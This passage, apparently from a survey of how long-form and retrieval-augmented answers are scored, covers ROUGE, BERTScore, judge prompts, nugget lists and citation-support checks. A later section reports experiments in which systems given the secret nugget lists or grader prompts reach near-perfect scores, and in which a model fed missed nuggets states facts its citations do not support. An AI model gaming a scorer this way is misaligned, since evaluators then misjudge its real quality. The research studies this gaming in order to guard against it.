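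ASQA uses a list of short answers differently. Its questions are ambiguous, and the dataset gives a short answer for each reading, so a script can check whether the long answer contains each one. This measures coverage as well as correctness. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* that the method does not work for long answers in general, because most questions come without such a list.

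### Long references and ROUGE

Another repair is to write a long reference and compare the whole answer with it. The usual score is ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the F1 form of ROUGE-L is 2L / (answer length + reference length).

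B and the long reference for the bridge question share the words "inspectors found cracks in two steel girders in june" in the same order. That is 9 words, and both texts have 18, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 9 / 36 = 0.50. This is lower than the token F1 of 0.61 because B mentions the closure before the cracks and the reference mentions it after. C scores 0.36, so the long reference at least puts it below B, but D scores 0.94 despite its wrong month.

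Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested ROUGE on long answers in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They used ELI5, which contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with about 12 human answers each. A system's score was its highest ROUGE-L against any of those answers. Their own system led the public leaderboard. To check whether its score reflected answer quality, they also scored obviously useless answers and human ones. The figures are for the validation questions, multiplied by 100.

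| What the script scored | ROUGE-L | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a random training question | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| RAG (the 2020 system) | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| BART + DPR, another retrieval system | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 | 26.7 |

Repeating the question five times as the answer scored higher on ROUGE-L than both older retrieval systems. Krishna and colleagues' system also outscored the longest human answer. But when people compared the two directly, 68% preferred the human answer, 14% preferred the system's, and the rest called it a tie.

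Length explains part of this. Extra words lower an answer's score against a three-word reference, but they give it more chances to match a long one. Krishna and colleagues confirmed that their system's ROUGE-L fell when they shortened its answers. The human figure may be a little low, because Reddit users can read the earlier answers and may deliberately add something different.

They also replaced the retrieved Wikipedia passages with random ones. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20, and people had little preference between the two sets of answers. To account for retrieval, the leaderboard used a combined score that set ROUGE-L to 0 whenever the top retrieved page was not the one annotators had marked. That score measures whether the system found the right page, but not whether the answer used it.

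The systems are obsolete, and at least 81% of ELI5's validation questions also appeared, reworded, in its training set. Neither problem affects the result for the copied question, which shows how high a ROUGE score a response can get without answering anything.

### ROUGE in 2026

ROUGE-L was still an official score at LongEval 2026, part of the European evaluation campaign CLEF. One task gave each system 47 questions about scientific literature, with ten candidate documents per question, and the organisers compared the answers with hidden references. They also computed citation precision (the share of cited documents that are relevant) and nugget coverage (the share of required facts that the answer covers). *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports these scores for four systems and the organisers' baseline.

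| System | ROUGE-L | Citation precision | Nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.082 | 0.200 | 0.124 |
| Standard RAG with Gemma 4 31B | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.210 |
| The same, with filters for weak passages and citations | 0.126 | 0.692 | 0.152 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, given all ten documents | 0.188 | 0.904 | 0.308 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking, given all ten documents | 0.169 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

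Every system scores below 0.2 on ROUGE-L. Claude Opus 4.7 cited only relevant documents and covered more than three times as many of the required facts as the baseline, but its ROUGE-L is 0.169. GPT-5.5 has the highest ROUGE-L, while Claude leads on the other two scores by wider margins.

Michaels and Johnson also had a judge model compare each claim with the documents that the answer cited. GPT-5.5 came last of their four systems, with 42% of its claims supported, against 74% for the standard RAG system. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge was a single uncalibrated model, but comparing the answers with a reference text could not have revealed the unsupported claims.

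ROUGE-L is even less useful for comparing similar systems. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (Yang and Wu, 2026) describes nine retrieval pipelines entered in the same task, all but one of them variations on the same design, with GPT-5.4 mini writing the answers. Their ROUGE-L scores ran from 0.147 to 0.167. Two of the pipelines had the same settings and served as a control, yet they scored 0.147 and 0.155, a difference equal to 40% of the whole range. Their nugget coverage differed by 0.004, about 5% of its range (0.282 to 0.367).

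The two scores also rank the nine pipelines differently. Of the 33 pairs that ROUGE-L separates, nugget coverage puts 20 in the opposite order. Yang and Wu conclude that ROUGE-L differences between systems with the same retrieval mostly reflect how the model happened to word the answer. One control pair and 47 questions are weak evidence for the exact size of the noise, but they are enough to show that a gap of 0.01 is too small to interpret.

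### Comparing meanings instead of words

BERTScore, published in 2020, matches words that are similar, not just identical. A language model called BERT turns each word of both texts into an embedding that depends on the surrounding sentence. For each word of the answer, BERTScore finds the reference word with the most similar embedding, then averages these similarities to get precision. It computes recall the same way, starting from the words of the reference, and combines the two into an F1. "Fractures in the metal beams" scored 0 on token F1 against "cracked steel girders", but BERTScore gives it credit because the embedding of "fractures" is close to that of "cracked", and the embedding of "beams" is close to that of "girders".

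The same tolerance hides errors. June and July appear in nearly the same contexts, so their embeddings are close and D loses little for the wrong month. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed how such scores have performed in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, and warn that two sentences with opposite meanings can score as similar when they differ by a negation, which is how C differs from a true answer. They also found that studies disagree about which variant of ROUGE works best. ROUGE-1 was the weakest in one study of news summaries and the closest to human judgement in another study on a different dataset.

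At LongEval, BERTScore ranked the five systems reported by Michaels and Johnson in the same order as ROUGE-L, with GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude. The organisers' baseline had a BERTScore of −0.118, presumably because they rescaled the score so that 0 marks the similarity of unrelated texts. BERTScore did a little better on Yang and Wu's nine pipelines, where it and nugget coverage ranked the same pipeline first.

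Whether either score works depends mostly on the question. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from seven models, now old, and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. For each score, the table gives the lowest and highest correlation with the human ratings among the seven models.

| Dataset | Questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge model |
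|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | Factual, one answer | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| ASQA | Factual, ambiguous | −0.02 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| ANTIQUE | Open-ended | −0.14 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.37 to 0.75 |

On factual questions with one answer, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with human ratings at least as well as a judge model from the GPT-4 family. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the two metrics had almost no correlation with human ratings, and for some models the correlation was slightly negative. On ASQA, searching responses for the listed short answers reached correlations of 0.10 to 0.57, better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore for most of the models. String matching can therefore work better than embeddings when the questions are factual and the list of answers is good.

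In 2022, Bulian and colleagues introduced BEM, a small classifier built on BERT. They collected human judgments of whether an answer was equivalent to a reference, then trained the model to predict the judgment from the question, the reference and the answer. Because its input includes the question, BEM can learn that "1995" and "in the autumn of 1995" are equivalent answers to one question but not to another. It runs on an ordinary computer and gives the same judgment every time. However, its training examples were short answers to SQuAD questions, not paragraphs, and a single judgment of equivalence cannot show that an answer is right about the cause but wrong about the date.

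In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of automatic scores, 12 in all, against expert judgement. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two long answers to a question from Reddit and explain why, and collected 260 judgements on 140 pairs. None of the scores reliably matched the experts' overall preferences, though some did better on a single quality, such as coherence or faithfulness.

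The experts did not always agree either. In the four fields with more than one expert, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. When experts disagree, no automatic score can match all of them. *LFQA-E*, a later benchmark, also objects that the pairs came without reference answers, which puts scores designed to use one at a disadvantage. The experts' explanations may be the most lasting part of the study. In a sample of 50, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 in a similar sample from crowd workers, and they were twice as likely to base their choice on completeness.

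### Asking a judge whether the reference answer is there

The repair that uses the most compute keeps the short reference and has a judge model check whether the answer contains it, in any wording. This solves the two problems that string matching leaves, length and paraphrase, but requires one model call per answer. The judge's mistakes depend largely on its instructions.

Two judge prompts from 2026 differ in how lenient they are. In *RIT-RAG* (2026), a paper on searching document collections, the judge must accept an answer that captures the key facts of any reference, even if it adds detail, as long as the detail is not wrong. The judge must reject vague answers and answers that contradict the references. The prompt in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) is more lenient. The judge accepts a list if one item matches and, when in doubt, marks a response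 correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it.

C should fail under the first prompt because it contradicts the reference. Under the second, it should fail by one rule for the same reason, but pass by the instruction for doubtful cases because it contains the words "cracked steel girders". An answer that gave the cause of the closure as "cracked girders, a failed bearing or a fire" would pass the second prompt outright.

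D should pass both if the judge has only the short reference, because "cracked steel girders" doesn't include a date. The *RIT-RAG* prompt rules out wrong details, but the judge receives only the question, the answer and the references, so it could reject July only if it already had information about the council's repair schedule. Checking for the reference answer verifies only that part of the response, however good the judge is.

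### The Argonne system as a best case

Sainju and colleagues combined nearly all of these repairs in their test at Argonne National Laboratory's Advanced Photon Source. Their benchmark has 50 questions. The records can answer 49 of them, and each of those has a short reference with aliases. Questions about device names, settings and dates suit this kind of matching well. The researchers scored the full system with containment match, window F1 and a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, that decided whether the response stated the right answer.

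In the paper's supplement, the full system scores 32.7% on containment, 70.3% on window F1 and 69.4% on judged accuracy. Even with aliases, containment missed more than half of the answers that the judge accepted. Window F1 is an average of partial scores and judged accuracy is a share of answers, so the two figures can be similar even if the metrics score individual questions differently. Their closeness therefore doesn't establish that the measurement is robust, though Sainju and colleagues take it as a sign that it is.

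The main table compares five versions of the system and adds strict vital recall, the share of essential facts that the answer states in full.

| Version | Window F1 | Judged accuracy | Strict vital recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Hybrid (keyword and meaning) | 73.3 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| Hybrid with repeated search | 67.1 | 60.6 | 66.1 |
| Hybrid with a graph of linked facts | 69.2 | 61.9 | 69.1 |
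| Full system | 71.2 | 64.1 | 70.3 |

The five versions rank in the same order by window F1 and judged accuracy, with hybrid retrieval first. By strict vital recall, the full system ranks first and hybrid retrieval fourth. This is probably because the first two scores measure whether the response contains one short answer, while recall measures how many of the essential facts it contains. The additional searching may therefore help more with the rest of the answer than with its main point.

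That explanation remains a guess, because none of the ten pairwise differences in strict vital recall is statistically reliable with so few questions. The reported scores are also inconsistent, with the full system getting 71.2 for F1 and 64.1 for accuracy in the main table but 70.3 and 69.4 in the supplement. The 5.3-point difference in accuracy is nearly as large as the 6.2-point gap between the best and worst of the five versions, and using the supplement's figure would move the full system from second to first on accuracy.

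One difference was large enough to be reliable. On 19 of the questions, the researchers replaced the model that re-ranks search results with an older method that often failed completely. Strict vital recall fell from 64.5% to 31.8% and judged accuracy from 78.9% to 42.1%, but window F1 fell only from 72.6% to 61.0%. An answer based on the wrong logbook entries usually still contains some of the right words, so its best window gets partial credit. Someone who saw only the F1 scores would have thought the system had become slightly worse, when its answers contained only about half as many of the essential facts as before.

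### Asking for an answer that is easy to check

Researchers can also keep the scoring simple by changing the questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) contains 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single, indisputable answer. A judge model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. BrowseComp (2025), also from OpenAI, applies the idea to systems that search the web. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The model can give an explanation of any length, but it must also give an exact final answer, which the judge compares with the reference.

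Requiring the model to give one final answer removes most of the difficulties with length, since the script or judge no longer has to find the answer in a paragraph. It also makes wrong answers easier to catch, because the model cannot list five causes and get credit for one of them.

Everything outside the final answer goes unscored. If D ended with "Final answer: cracked steel girders", it would get full marks and still give the resident the wrong month. An explanation could contradict the final answer without affecting the score. Citations don't count either, as with exact match and F1.

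The format also limits which questions a test can include. "Why is the Harbour Street bridge closed?" would have to become something like "Which parts of the Harbour Street bridge did inspectors find cracked?", which has one short answer but is not what the resident wanted to know. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge both limits. They describe BrowseComp as avoiding the problems of long answers and ambiguous questions, and they leave open whether models that do well on SimpleQA's short factual questions also write long answers that are accurate throughout.

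## Scoring what an answer covers with lists of required facts

Nugget scoring replaces the reference text with a list of nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain, such as "inspectors found cracks". A grader checks which nuggets the answer states, and the score is the share it finds. Extra words don't lower the score, and a paraphrase counts if the grader recognises it. Unlike SimpleQA and BrowseComp, nugget scoring doesn't need a short final answer.

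### How evaluators build the list

The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares search systems on shared tasks. In 2003 its question-answering track included "definition questions", which need a free-form answer instead of a name or a date. In the procedure Ellen Voorhees of NIST described, an assessor listed facts for each question, each specific enough to decide yes or no whether an answer contained it. The assessor marked the facts that every good answer needed as "vital", then checked every answer against the list. Evaluators call the remaining facts "okay", meaning helpful but not necessary.

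That is a lot of reading. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, a program that gives both the list-writing and the grading to language models. They built it for the TREC 2024 RAG Track, and it works as follows:

1. Gather the documents. People or a language model grade the passages retrieved for the question, and the program keeps every passage graded at least "related".
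2. Extract the facts. GPT-4o works through the passages and keeps updating a list of nuggets of 1 to 12 words each.
3. Merge duplicates. The prompt tells the model to remove repetition, keep at most 30 nuggets and put the most important first.
4. Mark each nugget as vital or okay.
5. Grade the answer. A model compares the answer with the list and marks each nugget as fully stated, partly stated or not stated.
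6. Average the grades.

TREC calls the grades full, partial and no support. They describe whether the answer contains the nugget, not whether a cited source backs the answer.

People can take over any of these steps. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which several models each draft a list and GPT-4.1 merges the drafts. NIST assessors then reword unclear nuggets, split those that hold several facts and correct the vital and okay labels. *FreshStack* (2025), a test of search over technical documents, instead uses GPT-4o to break existing Stack Overflow answers into nuggets. This avoids gathering and grading documents, but the list can include only what those answers mention.

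### Turning grades into a score

The usual headline figure is strict vital recall, which Sainju and colleagues also reported for the Argonne system:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully stated / all vital nuggets

A lenient version gives half credit for a nugget that the answer states in part:

lenient vital recall = (vital nuggets fully stated + 0.5 × vital nuggets partly stated) / all vital nuggets

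The most lenient version applies the same formula to every nugget on the list, including the okay ones. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) reports both the strictest score, called Nugget-Strict, and the most lenient, called Nugget-All. For both, a system's score is its average over all questions.

Suppose the list for the bridge question has two vital nuggets, "cracks were found" and "the cracks are in the steel girders", and one okay nugget, "work ends in June". Answers B and C say the bridge should reopen in June, which implies the end of the work without stating it, so a careful grader might mark that nugget as partly stated.

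| Answer | Cracks found (vital) | In the steel girders (vital) | Work ends in June (okay) | Strict vital recall | Lenient recall, all nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, brief) | Full | Full | No | 1 | 0.67 |
| B (correct, complete) | Full | Full | Partial | 1 | 0.83 |
| C (denies the cause) | No | No | Partial | 0 | 0.17 |
| D (wrong month) | Full | Full | No | 1 | 0.67 |

Both scores put C last, unlike containment match and F1 against the short reference. The lenient score also puts B first. But D, which gives the wrong month, has the same scores as A, which gives no month. Recall counts the required facts that are present, so a false statement lowers the score only if it replaces one of them. If B also falsely claimed that the council had sold the bridge to a hotel chain, its scores would not change.

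A nugget score is hard to interpret without knowing which list and formula produced it. Pradeep and colleagues show a GPT-4o answer to the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", with five nuggets from an automatic list and five from a list that people had edited. On the automatic nuggets, the answer states two of the four vital ones and part of a third, so its strict vital recall is 0.50 and its lenient score over all five is 0.60. The edited sample has one vital nugget, which the answer states, and four okay ones, which it doesn't, so strict vital recall rises to 1.00 and the lenient score falls to 0.20. These aren't the answer's official scores, because the full lists are longer and because a model graded one list and a person the other.

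Strict scoring also depends on how much each nugget contains. One of the vital nuggets in the 2025 track was "Business interests shape athlete pay, media rights, and management structures". An answer that covers pay and media rights but not management gets a partial grade, which strict recall counts as 0. If the assessor had split the nugget into three, the same answer would have received credit for two.

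### Nuggets as questions, and key points

Some evaluators write each nugget as a question with a set of accepted answers. Auto-ARGUE, a program for grading reports that cite their sources, works this way. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, give an example from a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup: "How much did the court order Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson?" A judge model checks whether each sentence of the report gives an accepted answer. A separate prompt checks the citations.

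Auto-ARGUE's coverage score credits a nugget only if the report cites a document that contains it, as Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Relevance*. AutoNuggetizer also credits uncited facts, so Auto-ARGUE can be stricter, and the two programs can give different recall on the same text.

Key point recall (KPR) takes its facts from the documents that the model under test actually received. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LONG2RAG*, gave nine models 280 questions with five retrieved documents each, at an average of about 2,400 words per document. For each question, the score is

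KPR = key points that the answer states / all key points in its documents

and the benchmark averages this over the questions. Key points have no vital or okay labels, and a grader marks each one as present or absent. If the retriever had found only the council notice about the bridge, the repair date would not be on the list and answer A would be complete. KPR therefore measures how well a model uses what it was given, and it can't reveal that the search missed something.

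Models drafting these lists seem more likely to include an unneeded fact than to miss a needed one. In a check on ten questions, GPT-4-Turbo found 98.5% of the key points that people had found, but only about 30% of the points it listed met the definition of a key point. On the final 280 questions, human annotators still removed 44% of the points left after an automatic filter. Each unnecessary item lowers the score of every answer that leaves it out.

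### The TREC RAG Tracks of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 track used queries from Bing's search logs. For 2025 the organisers wrote 105 longer requests of two or three sentences, called narratives. One begins "I'm interested in sports' societal impact" and covers pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training and mindset. Systems could write at most 400 words. Assessors chose and judged 22 of the requests.

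When requests are this broad, an answer could get a decent plain recall score by covering one part thoroughly and ignoring the rest. The organisers therefore also split each request into sub-questions, using GPT-4.1 models and then human reviewers, and assigned every nugget to a sub-question. An answer covers a sub-question if it fully states at least one of the nuggets assigned to it.

Upadhyay and colleagues show how this works with five nuggets from the sports request:

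| Nugget | Label | Sub-question | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete compensation is highly unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation | Full |
| International events foster national pride | Vital | Sports and culture | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business influences | Partial |
| Sports foster social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Societal impact | Full |
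| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | Okay | Business influences | None |

Strict vital recall on this sample is 1/3, and the answer covers two of the four sub-questions. It covers one of those two only through an okay nugget, so an answer can cover a sub-question without stating anything vital about it.

In the fully human version, where people edited the nuggets and graded the answers, the best system covered 70% of the sub-questions but had a strict vital recall of 0.39, meaning its answers fully stated only about two in five of the facts that assessors considered essential. The worst of the 20 systems compared covered 16% of the sub-questions and had a strict vital recall of 0.06. The 400-word limit may explain part of the low recall, since a broad request can have more vital facts than fit.

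The 0.39 also depends on the scoring method. The same system scored 0.48 when GPT-4.1 graded its answers against the same edited nuggets, 0.49 when the nuggets were also automatic, and 0.43 when the relevance grades were automatic too. A system that reports 0.45 from its own automatic run has therefore not necessarily beaten the 2025 winner.

*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition from a participant's side. It had 119 requests averaging 83 words, and the answer limit rose to 1,024 words. The collection grew to about 553 million documents. Every team had to do its own searching because the organisers dropped the task that supplied passages. The organisers kept nugget scoring and also had people compare answers in pairs.

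On 25 of the requests from 2026, the DM-Lab system had a vital recall of 0.461 with human nugget assessment but only 0.077 with automatic grading. The 2025 winner showed the opposite pattern, with higher automatic scores than human ones. Irankhah and colleagues don't establish the cause, which could be the lists, the grader or the unusual style of the answers. Until someone finds out, neither score can safely be compared with the 2025 results.

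### Lists that leave out good answers

Like a reference answer, a nugget list can omit correct points, though the problem is milder. Its facts come from documents that somebody retrieved and judged relevant, so an answer gets no credit for a correct and important point that none of those documents contain. The vital and okay labels are also opinions, and under strict vital recall they decide whether a fact counts at all.

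Some questions don't fit a fixed list of facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which traditional dishes contain a given ingredient. A good answer names several, but no particular dish is required, so two answers with different dishes can be equally good. Both would score as incomplete against a list of independent facts. For questions about a process, such as how an object reached its modern form, an answer could match every item on a list while giving the steps in the wrong order.

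Meta AI's GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions, each about a photograph, mostly taken with smart glasses. For each question, a language model drafts a structured description of a complete answer, and people check it. The description can require all items in a list, accept any few of them, or require steps in a particular order. Fixed rules turn the description into a flat list of checks, about 15 per question, because judge models grade simple checks more consistently than complicated ones.

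A list of seven acceptable dishes becomes one essential check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven less important checks, one for each dish. An answer that names two of the dishes passes the essential check, and one that names more earns extra credit. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score. Open lists like this appear in 86% of the questions.

GAMUT sorts its checks into three levels of importance and separates facts that an answer omits from facts that it gets wrong. The score for each level is

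s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M is the number of checks the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it misses and C the number it contradicts. The final score gives the essential level a weight of 0.6, the valuable level 0.3 and background 0.1. If a question has no checks at one level, the others share its weight.

In the bridge example, the two vital nuggets become essential checks and the June nugget becomes a valuable one. If the two levels share the missing weight in proportion, the essential checks count for two thirds and the valuable one for one third. B then scores 0.83, A 0.67, D 0.33 and C −0.50. A now ranks above D, as the resident would want, because leaving out the date lowers the score less than getting it wrong. This works only for errors about facts on the list, so a false claim that the council had sold the bridge would still not lower the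 score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.7 out of 100, the highest of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested. Its answers left 29% of the checks unaddressed and contradicted 4%. Part of the difficulty was recognizing the object in the photograph, since the same model scored 73.7 when the question named it. Every model omitted facts more often than it contradicted them, which suggests that a test of accuracy alone would miss most of what these answers lack or get wrong.

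### Longer answers and denser ones

Adding text to an answer can raise its recall but not lower it. Qi and colleagues found that key point recall rose almost in proportion to answer length for some of the models they tested, though not for Qwen2-72B. Their prompt encouraged this by asking the models for as many important points as possible.

To balance recall, Qi and colleagues added key point precision, the share of points in the answer that come from the retrieved documents, and combined the two into an F1. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.579 and a precision of 0.323, while the much smaller Phi-3-mini had 0.434 and 0.337. They attribute GPT-4o's lower precision to knowledge it had learned in training and added to its answers. Some of those additions may well have been correct and useful, but this F1 counts anything missing from the list as an error, much as token F1 does with words missing from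 the reference answer.

Coverage can also be divided by length. Auto-ARGUE reports nugget density, the number of nuggets covered divided by the number of sentences. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage per token and compares it with that of an ideal set of passages. Density discourages padding but rewards cramming facts together even more than recall does.

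The DM-Lab system, for example, extracts claims from the retrieved documents, turns each into a sentence of 12 to 28 words and adds sentences until the word limit is near. Its 2026 answers averaged 996 words, with the sentences in the order the program picked them. Irankhah and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce a list of facts with weak transitions, and that someone comparing two answers may care about organisation and direct advice, which nuggets don't measure. A bridge answer made of 60 true sentences in no particular order would score very well on recall, but the resident would have to search through them to find the date.

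### What a system gains from knowing the list

Developers can also build the scoring method into the system it tests. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, CRUCIBLE, in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It writes its own list of question-and-answer nuggets from the retrieved documents, finds a sentence for each one and joins the sentences into a report. On 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track, which uses news in Chinese, Russian and Persian, CRUCIBLE had a nugget recall of 0.584, compared with 0.230 for GINGER, another system that organises its answers around nuggets.

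CRUCIBLE may simply be better, but its developers had worked closely with the track's organisers and the makers of Auto-ARGUE. GINGER's developers had built their system for a different track with a different scorer. *Insider Knowledge*, by largely the same group, tests how much such knowledge helps by giving CRUCIBLE secret details of the evaluation one at a time.

In one test, CRUCIBLE checked its draft sentences with Auto-ARGUE's own prompts and discarded those that failed. Nugget density rose by 11% to 140%, depending on report length, but recall mostly fell because the filter could only remove sentences. In another test, replacing CRUCIBLE's own nugget list with the official one raised nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both the official list and Auto-ARGUE's prompts, CRUCIBLE scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on recall, density, sentence relevance and citation support.

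Dietz and colleagues don't regard these scores as real progress. They compared two reports on one topic, one from the ordinary system and one from the version with the prompts and the list, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations in the second report more trustworthy. A single pair judged by the researchers is weak evidence, but a jump to near-perfect scores should have been obvious to them.

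Participants don't receive the official list, so the experiment is an extreme case. More realistically, a system could guess what is on the list. CRUCIBLE generated the question about Dewayne Johnson's payment by itself, even though people had written the official nuggets without help from a language model. Lists that a model drafts should be easier to guess, particularly for a system that runs on the same model. A system can guess the list even if its developers don't intend to cheat.

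Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the nuggets and prompts secret and sharing test collections through platforms that score systems blind, as TREC's Auto-Judge track does. They also suggest using several prompts, or judge models kept from developers, and testing a scorer with probes like theirs before trusting it. Secrecy prevents leaks but does much less against guessing, and using a different evaluation method alongside the nuggets is probably better protection against that.

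The same doubt applies to GAMUT. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the questions and rubrics, served as the main judge and came first, with another Gemini model second. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade all the answers and got the same ranking, which makes a biased judge unlikely. But the second judge used the same rubrics, so the check can't show whether they favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention. Human annotators revised the rubrics, which should reduce any such bias, but they started from Gemini's drafts.

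### Facts retrieved and facts stated

Evaluators can also use nuggets to score the search step. They mark which nuggets each retrieved passage contains, and the share of nuggets found shows how complete an answer could be. Samuel and colleagues ran 15 combinations of search methods through several RAG pipelines to see whether this share predicts how complete the answer is. For single questions, the correlation between retrieval coverage and the answer's nugget coverage was between 0.26 and 0.56. When they averaged over the NeuCLIR requests, the correlation was 0.81 for a pipeline that searches once and 0.29 for one that keeps searching until it finds no gaps. They conclude that retrieval coverage is a useful and efficient stand-in for scoring answers, which seems right for simple pipelines.

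The retrieved passages set an upper limit on coverage that answers rarely reach. Ju and colleagues gave a small Llama model passages that together answered every sub-question of a request. Its answers covered 65% of the sub-questions on one dataset and 62% on another, compared with 27% and 21% without any passages. Human-written summaries scored about 95% on the same test, so the judge was not the main reason for the model's lower scores.

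Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, found that better retrieval may not improve answers. On 54 questions from the 2024 track, they compared ten documents chosen by their own method with an ideal choice of ten based on the official nuggets. The ideal documents contained 0.89 of the nuggets, compared with 0.80 for their method's documents. The answers stated 0.25 of the nuggets with the ideal documents and 0.27 with their method's, a difference too small to be meaningful. The answers came from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might make better use of the additional facts.

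A second look at the same documents did help. Strict vital recall rose from 0.34 to 0.42 after two rounds in which the model criticised its own answer, named the documents it had underused and rewrote the answer. Tu and colleagues also gave the model the text of the nuggets it had missed, to test what a leaked list would do. The share of retrieved nuggets that reached the answer rose from about 0.33 to 0.77. This version would have looked by far the best on nugget recall alone, but the share of factual sentences that the cited documents supported fell from 0.70 to 0.41, because the model repeated facts that it couldn't trace to any source.

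## Checking whether the cited sources support the answer

A plain nugget score measures whether a fact is in the answer but not where it came from, so it would have missed the weaker citations that Tu and colleagues found. Support scores measure whether the sources back up the answer. Evaluators compute them by comparing each sentence with the passage it cites, or by splitting the answer into small claims and checking each one against the sources. Neither method needs a reference answer.

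### True, supported, retrieved, or in the reference

People often conflate four properties of a statement: whether it is true, whether the passage it cites supports it, whether another retrieved passage supports it, and whether it matches the reference answer. The examples in the table are statements about the bridge, where work ends in June according to the schedule.

| Statement and citation | True | Cited passage supports it | Some retrieved passage supports it | In the long reference |
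|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The work ends in June", citing the schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, citing the council notice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, citing the schedule, after the work has overrun into August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A bus route crosses the bridge" (correct, but in neither document), citing the notice | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The work ends in July", citing the schedule | No | No | No | No |

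The answer in the overrun row is faithful to an incorrect source. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) also notes that this can happen. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from PerplexityAI, a search engine built on a language model. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia makes the same claim, but a table in Wikipedia lists only one award. A checker given only the sentence would have marked the false claim as supported.

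An answer can also be correct when its citations don't support it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had ChatGPT answer ELI5 questions from memory, then used a program to attach the most similar retrieved passage to each sentence. These answers contained 18.6% of the main claims in the reference answers, compared with 12.0% when the same model wrote from retrieved passages. But the citations supported only 15.5% of the sentences in the answers from memory, compared with 51.1% in the answers written from passages.

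The difference between the cited passages and everything retrieved also matters in current systems. At LongEval, Michaels and Johnson checked each claim against both the cited documents and all ten documents that the system had received. The share of supported claims hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (52.8% to 55.3%), but it rose from 42% to 56% for GPT-5.5, so about one in seven of GPT-5.5's claims had support only in a document that the answer didn't cite. The remaining 44% had no support in any of the ten. Michaels and Johnson attribute these claims to what the model learned in training. Many may be true, but nobody checked them.

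### Comparing each sentence with its citation

The benchmark that Gao and colleagues built, ALCE, is still a common starting point. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counted nine later studies that had reused it, and only one other benchmark in its field that anyone had reused more than once. ALCE cuts its documents into 100-word passages, lets a system cite up to three per sentence, and scores the citations as follows:

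1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. For each sentence, join the cited passages into one text and ask an inference model (a model that decides whether one text follows from another) whether the sentence follows from it. The sentence scores 1 if it does, and 0 if it doesn't or has no citation.
3. Average over the sentences. This is citation recall.
4. Score each citation. It gets 0 if its sentence failed step 2. It also gets 0 if the passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without that passage. Otherwise it gets 1.
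5. Average over the citations. This is citation precision.

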